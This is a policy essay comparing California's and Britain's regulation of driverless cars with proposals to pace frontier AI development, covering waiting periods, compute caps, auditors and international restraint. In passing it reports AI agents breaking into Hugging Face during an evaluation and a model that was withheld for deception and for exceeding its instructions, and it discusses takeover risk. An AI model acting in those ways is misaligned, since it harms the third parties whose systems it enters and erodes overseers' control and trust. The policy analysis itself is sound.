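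It is harder to show that Waymo would have lost its permission under a weaker regulator. Arizona, which had hardly any regulatory staff or rules, also suspended one company and let the rest continue. Cruise was also fairly easy to single out because the DMV accused it of misleading officials. Suspending Cruise alone would have been difficult to defend if the investigation had found a flaw that every company's software shared.

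The argument continued after the suspension. In 2024 the legislature passed a law that requires every driverless car company to keep an emergency telephone line and lets police report traffic violations by the cars. The California State Assembly cites a University of California, Berkeley survey in which only 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists, and 47% of other drivers, trusted driverless cars. Waymo's service still grew, because a taxi company needs a permit and willing passengers more than the trust of other road users.

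### The freeway restriction of November 2026

The April 2026 rules gave the DMV milder powers than suspension. It can now limit a company's fleet, area, hours, speed or operation in bad weather, or require a human in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by showing that it has fixed the problem.

The DMV used these powers against Waymo within seven months. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides that year, from late May, after similar incidents. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports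 that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Austin and Miami. The DMV's order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but it affected passengers in three other states, much as Cruise's suspension had in 2023. Companies use largely the same software everywhere, so they have good reason to take a warning from one place seriously in the rest.

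Waymo's city service continued, and Fortune reported in November that it was still giving more than half a million rides a week. In June, by contrast, the export-control order had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers, whatever they used it for.

Waymo's case suggests that a regulator with a narrow power can avoid halting a company completely, although several circumstances made restraint easier. Nobody was injured on the freeway, nobody accused Waymo of hiding evidence, and Waymo had shown in May that it would stop voluntarily. The DMV might have negotiated the same result under the old rules, as it did when it got Cruise to halve its fleet. Officials may also use a mild power more readily than a drastic one. In the eight years before the 2026 rules, the DMV took formal action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. If it now restricts companies every few months,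 the total disruption could grow even though each restriction is smaller.

A narrow restriction also requires officials to know which part of a service is dangerous. Until 2026, companies with deployment permits had to report crashes to the federal regulator but not to the DMV. The DMV learned of cars stuck in traffic from news reports and social media. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now report such stops, so the DMV should be better able to target its restrictions.

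Waymo's safety comparison may help explain why the DMV left the city service alone, though nothing shows that officials relied on it. The company calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. This is a large sample for injuries but a small one for deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The comparison also does not count harms such as blocking a fire engine. From 2028 California will let local authorities penalise companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

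### Waiting for a legal route in Britain

British law long allowed companies to test self-driving cars with a safety driver but gave them no clear way to run a commercial service without one. The Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. It makes a company, not the person in the car, responsible for how an approved car drives itself.

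The Act didn't open the market immediately, because ministers still had to write detailed regulations, and the government did not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027. In June 2025 the government brought small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026. Wayve, a British developer, then announced a London trial with Uber, and Waymo announced plans for the city in October. Taxi-like pilots also need consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

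Even on the faster timetable, the first British pilots would come more than five years after Waymo's launch in Phoenix. Some of that gap reflects companies' preference for American cities, but the plans announced after June 2025 suggest that the lack of a legal route had also held companies back. A new permit system can therefore speed up deployment where companies previously had no legal way to deploy, as Utah's sandbox did for automated prescriptions.

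### How frontier models differ

The harms from driverless cars are local, easy to count and usually visible at once. Crashes are often recorded on video, and officials can compare their rate per mile with that of human drivers. Language models have no unit of use equivalent to the mile. If someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack, the victim may be in another country, may not notice for months and may never learn that AI was involved.

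California could also start Cruise with 30 cars on quiet streets at night and widen the permit later, whereas an AI model can reach millions of people on its first day. Filters or a list of approved customers might partly restrict a closed model, but users try to get around filters, while a Waymo passenger can't make the car take a freeway. The DMV could wait to see where the cars failed on the road and then restrict that kind of driving. An AI regulator would have to find many of a model's dangerous uses through its own tests, before anyone was harmed.

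## What each answer implies for AI safety strategy

Delaying a model's release reduces some dangers much more than others. If the main worry is that criminals will use the model for cyberattacks, the delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. If the worry is that a company will lose control of its models, or build a far more capable one before anyone knows how to make it safe, the delay helps much less, because the company still has the model.

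People who want AI to be safe need to know whether a regulator would slow anything down and, if so, what. They disagree about how valuable extra time would be and how far to trust governments with power over releases.

### Who should want slower releases

The case for delay is strongest for people who think the dangers are extreme. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Grace also thinks society would be unlikely to leave such a useful technology switched off for long. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues instead that progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence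 would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

Both discuss stopping development. A regulator that delayed one model by a few weeks probably wouldn't scare investors away permanently, but it wouldn't gain much time either.

Companies also have to use the extra time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they should use it to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%.

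In Gan's model, the company reaches each level of capability on the same date as before, so all of the benefit comes from the safety research. The percentages depend on assumptions about how much that research achieves, which nobody can measure yet. But the model gives safety advocates a reason to accept slower deployment if it frees computing power for safety work. A regulator that only postpones a launch does not control how the company uses that computing power.

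### Why a held-back model can still advance the frontier

Companies use their own models to build the next ones. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this as a reason to bring their forecasts forward. They now expect AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

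Keeping a model off the market doesn't stop this work and might speed it up, because serving fewer customers leaves the company with more chips to spare.

A model can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule covering only public release wouldn't have prevented it. Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

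### Delays that companies chose

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving from frontier development to work such as alignment. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

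A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued its other research and development, so it could presumably start training in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate also covers only when capabilities arrive. If Anthropic improves its security enough to prevent its weights from being stolen, the delay could be very valuable even though it barely postpones the next model.

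Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in capability research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table compares forecasts of what these measures would do.

| Measure | Forecast delay | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before research use | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
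| 14-day wait before research use | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait before research use | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait before research use | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year until AI research accelerates sharply | Larsen and Dean |

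A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay in pretraining because it applies to every new model and reduces the help that researchers get from AI. But Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. All the forecasts come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. The delay from a waiting period also depends on companies observing it throughout the period of rapid progress.

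OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra affected a different step. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions.

Anthropic postponed training a model, while OpenAI withheld a trained model from customers. OpenAI's decision therefore gave customers more direct protection, but it didn't by itself prevent employees from using the model. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment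 tests and close monitoring for models that staff use internally, but OpenAI runs these checks itself and can change them.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Adler wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of companies' ad hoc choices. A regulator could require rivals to meet a cautious company's standard, which might delay them a lot while adding little delay for that company.

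### Open models and foreign competitors

A national delay also has less effect if customers can get a similar model elsewhere. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones on general measures. The 19-day hold on Fable 5 was much shorter than that gap. By the end of a four- or five-month hold, people could probably download a comparable model, and they could remove its safeguards. The gap may be different for a particular skill such as hacking, and that gap matters more for deciding whether a hold is worthwhile.

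America's lead over China could also grow if American companies released less. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts that lead at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Withholding a new model would make distillation harder, since outsiders couldn't query it.

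Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the US would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei says little about international coordination and seems to expect that good domestic choices could be enough.

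Whether such an agreement is realistic depends partly on each side's incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both went slowly, but each gains by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks AI may be closer to a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to go slowly if it expects the other to do the same. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

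In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, it falls to 10%. Let *V* be the value of surviving in a world that the country leads, *M* the value of surviving if neither side rushed, and count extinction as zero. When the rival goes slowly, the country should do the same if

0.9*M* > 0.5*V*,

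which holds as long as *M* is more than about 56% of *V*. If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too. Trust therefore matters, and so does a way to verify what the other side is doing. Carlsmith warns that real governments may not believe in the danger at all, in which case they would rush regardless.

The same problem arises between companies. Anthropic has proposed a joint slowdown, provided the leading developers take part and can credibly show that they have slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, doubts that the company really wants to slow down. If a regulator could check whether every company had slowed, Anthropic's sincerity would matter less.

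Companies could also pause without waiting for a regulator. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander's argument against one company pausing alone. Irving defends a limited pause, in which the company moves its researchers to alignment and product work and resumes training if nobody follows. He also disputes that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause. The company would still have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

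### Proposals to slow research

The AI Futures Project would mostly regulate how companies develop models, with four options that become harder to run:

- Pause improvements to frontier models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Require them to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- Let them use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research.
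- Set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors estimate for each company.

The AI Futures Project would choose either the spending minimums or the nine-month rule, but not both. With the minimums, a regulator could slow companies' development of new models while increasing public deployment of existing ones.

In Gan's model, by contrast, customers are often the better source of computing power for safety research. The difference arises largely because Gan's regulator has to limit how long it delays any new capability, whereas the AI Futures Project wants that delay.

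The minimums require less scientific expertise than a licensing system. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their illustrative breakdown, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research and 19% on serving customers. They would cap capability research at 15%. An auditor could check much of this without knowing how dangerous a model is, but would still have to decide which jobs count as capability research, a category Larsen and Dean admit they can't define precisely.

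An upper limit on risk would require far more judgement. In the AI Futures Project's example, each company could run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. With three companies whose risks are independent, the cumulative risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is an enormous risk, but it estimates a 75% chance of AI takeover in the same scenario at full speed. These figures are guesses, and an assessor would struggle to tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one.

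### If capacity speeds releases

A safety advocate might still support a regulator that brings releases forward. Officials would learn about a model before it reached millions of people, and the developer would have a reason to fix its safeguards early. The AI Futures Project sees a benefit in the public getting a model before the company's own researchers can use it, since governments and other organisations would have longer to respond before the model affected AI research. An advocate who agrees could accept a quicker release in exchange for slower internal use.

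This bargain makes less sense if the main danger comes from customers. It also fails for models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) recommends pacing to people who want faster progress, arguing that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If Rao is right, accelerationists and safety advocates could support the same policy for opposite reasons. Safety advocates might then get better safeguards but less time than they hoped for.

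Critics worry that regulators would approve a dangerous race. Anthropic defends its strategy as a "race to the top", in which its good practices pressure rivals to match them. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also makes its rivals race for more capable models, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". A regulator that adopted those practices as its standard could approve models quickly without making them safe enough. Its approval would probably reassure the public more than a voluntary test does, which would strengthen the objection that testing lends approval to unsafe models.

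A government might also tell the regulator to promote the industry. Giving the two jobs to separate agencies, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974, would reduce this risk but leave the regulator with less reason to decide quickly.

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with AI regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Approval would then protect companies less from liability, so they would still have a reason to look for dangers the regulator missed. But approval would also give a hospital or bank less legal certainty, which could slow adoption.

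### What to build first

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality", which puts capacity before strict rules, could appeal both to people who expect stronger state capacity to speed up releases and to people who expect it to slow them. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a given measure, because they think a 5% chance of improving such an important transition is worth far more than the measure costs.

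They oppose licensing now because governments have often regulated new technologies badly. For example, the United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. They also argue that governments struggle to change course once committed to a system. Carlsmith is more willing to accept strict domestic rules if AI could threaten everyone's life. He thinks it reasonable to ban a project until a neutral third party certifies its safety, with evidence at least as detailed as regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight.

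Winter and Bullock would first have companies publish non-sensitive information and report the rest to a secure government office. A proposed federal reporting rule, which the government abandoned after Trump took office, would have required roughly five companies to send one email every few months. Once companies were reporting, auditors could check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

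Whistleblowers could reveal what companies leave out. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing them. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on more general laws. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect reports of serious dangers even if the company had broken no law.

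They also favour rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. These rules would let a government prepare strict measures without imposing them yet, provided somebody could reliably measure the trigger.

The strongest objection to this plan is that it may take too long. Winter and Bullock think the preparation will take years, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research in 2027. If both are right, governments will still be preparing when they need to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI.

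In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) concludes from forecasts that AGI is near that safety advocates should press companies directly and lobby California for a pause or aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He would turn to the federal government mainly after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. This plan makes sense if AI is about to speed up its own development, but if the forecasts are wrong, it could use up political goodwill needed for the slower work of building institutions.

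The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order companies to slow down with almost no further preparation, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. It also wants to start training auditors and testing the rules now, so its immediate plans overlap considerably with Winter and Bullock's. Verified information about what companies do internally would help both, because without it officials could not enforce a limit on research or know when one had become necessary.

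### Guarding against abuse

A government with power over releases might use it against a company it disliked, as critics of the 2026 interventions fear. Amodei would let officials block releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather have officials make those judgements than companies, which would weigh their own profits against public danger.

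The AI Futures Project favours numerical limits partly for this reason. If every frontier company faces the same limit on the share of its computing power it can use for capability research, officials have less room to single one out. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but outsiders could prove this more easily than bias in a risk assessment.

A fixed share gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, but the AI Futures Project thinks time would be more valuable later, when AI systems could help with safety research. It also gives a company no credit for using a safer but less efficient method. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards because this rewards companies for making their models safer.

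Carlsmith worries more about international restraint. An agreement strong enough to control AI everywhere could concentrate power dangerously, while restraint by democracies alone could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Carlsmith wants the ability to slow development but, because of these risks, accepts that using it may sometimes be a mistake even when AI still poses a considerable risk.

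### Designs for a regulator

The options below could be combined, and their effects depend heavily on the details.

| Design | Likely effect on speed | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decision deadline | Faster, if the office has enough staff | Worse, if officials approve a model because time has run out |
| Power to restrict part of a model's use | Fewer complete withdrawals, but perhaps more restrictions | Better, if users can't get around the restriction |
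| Published criteria | Faster, because companies can prepare | Better scrutiny of officials, but companies may train models to pass the test |
| Licensed private auditors | Faster, if the government lacks specialists | Depends on the auditors' access and independence |
| Oversight of internal deployment | Little effect on the current release, but later models may take longer | Better protection against harm before release and rapid self-improvement |
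| SB 53 | Almost no delay | More public information, with little checking |

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. If the model can then go on sale, an understaffed office may let a dangerous one through. If it can't, officials can block a release by doing nothing. A compromise would be to let selected customers use the model until officials decide, which would limit the harm in either case. Drug approvals made just before deadlines have been linked to later safety problems, which is another reason to give the office enough specialists.

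Private auditors could help a government like that of the United States, whose own testing centre is small. But companies that could choose and pay their own auditors would have a reason to pick lenient ones. The AI Futures Project proposes averaging the estimates of several assessors, with each assessor given the same weight for every company, so that no developer could choose the most favourable. Such inspection seems practical, since Anthropic already gives METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic invited them, though, and a law would have to require developers that objected to give the same access.

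Amodei would also require a risk assessment each time a company begins training or internally deploying a new frontier model. SB 53 requires much less, which is why it causes so little delay. He wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. This would protect the public if the federal regulator were weak, but several states might impose separate reviews, and a developer would have to wait for the slowest one.

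Oversight of internal use could run at the same time as a public launch. A regulator might let customers use a model after a short review but bar the developer from using it in capability research for another 60 or 90 days. The developer could start earning back its training costs, so it would have less reason to resist the restriction. Auditors would have to watch for ways around the rule, such as the developer buying training data that another company generated with the new model.
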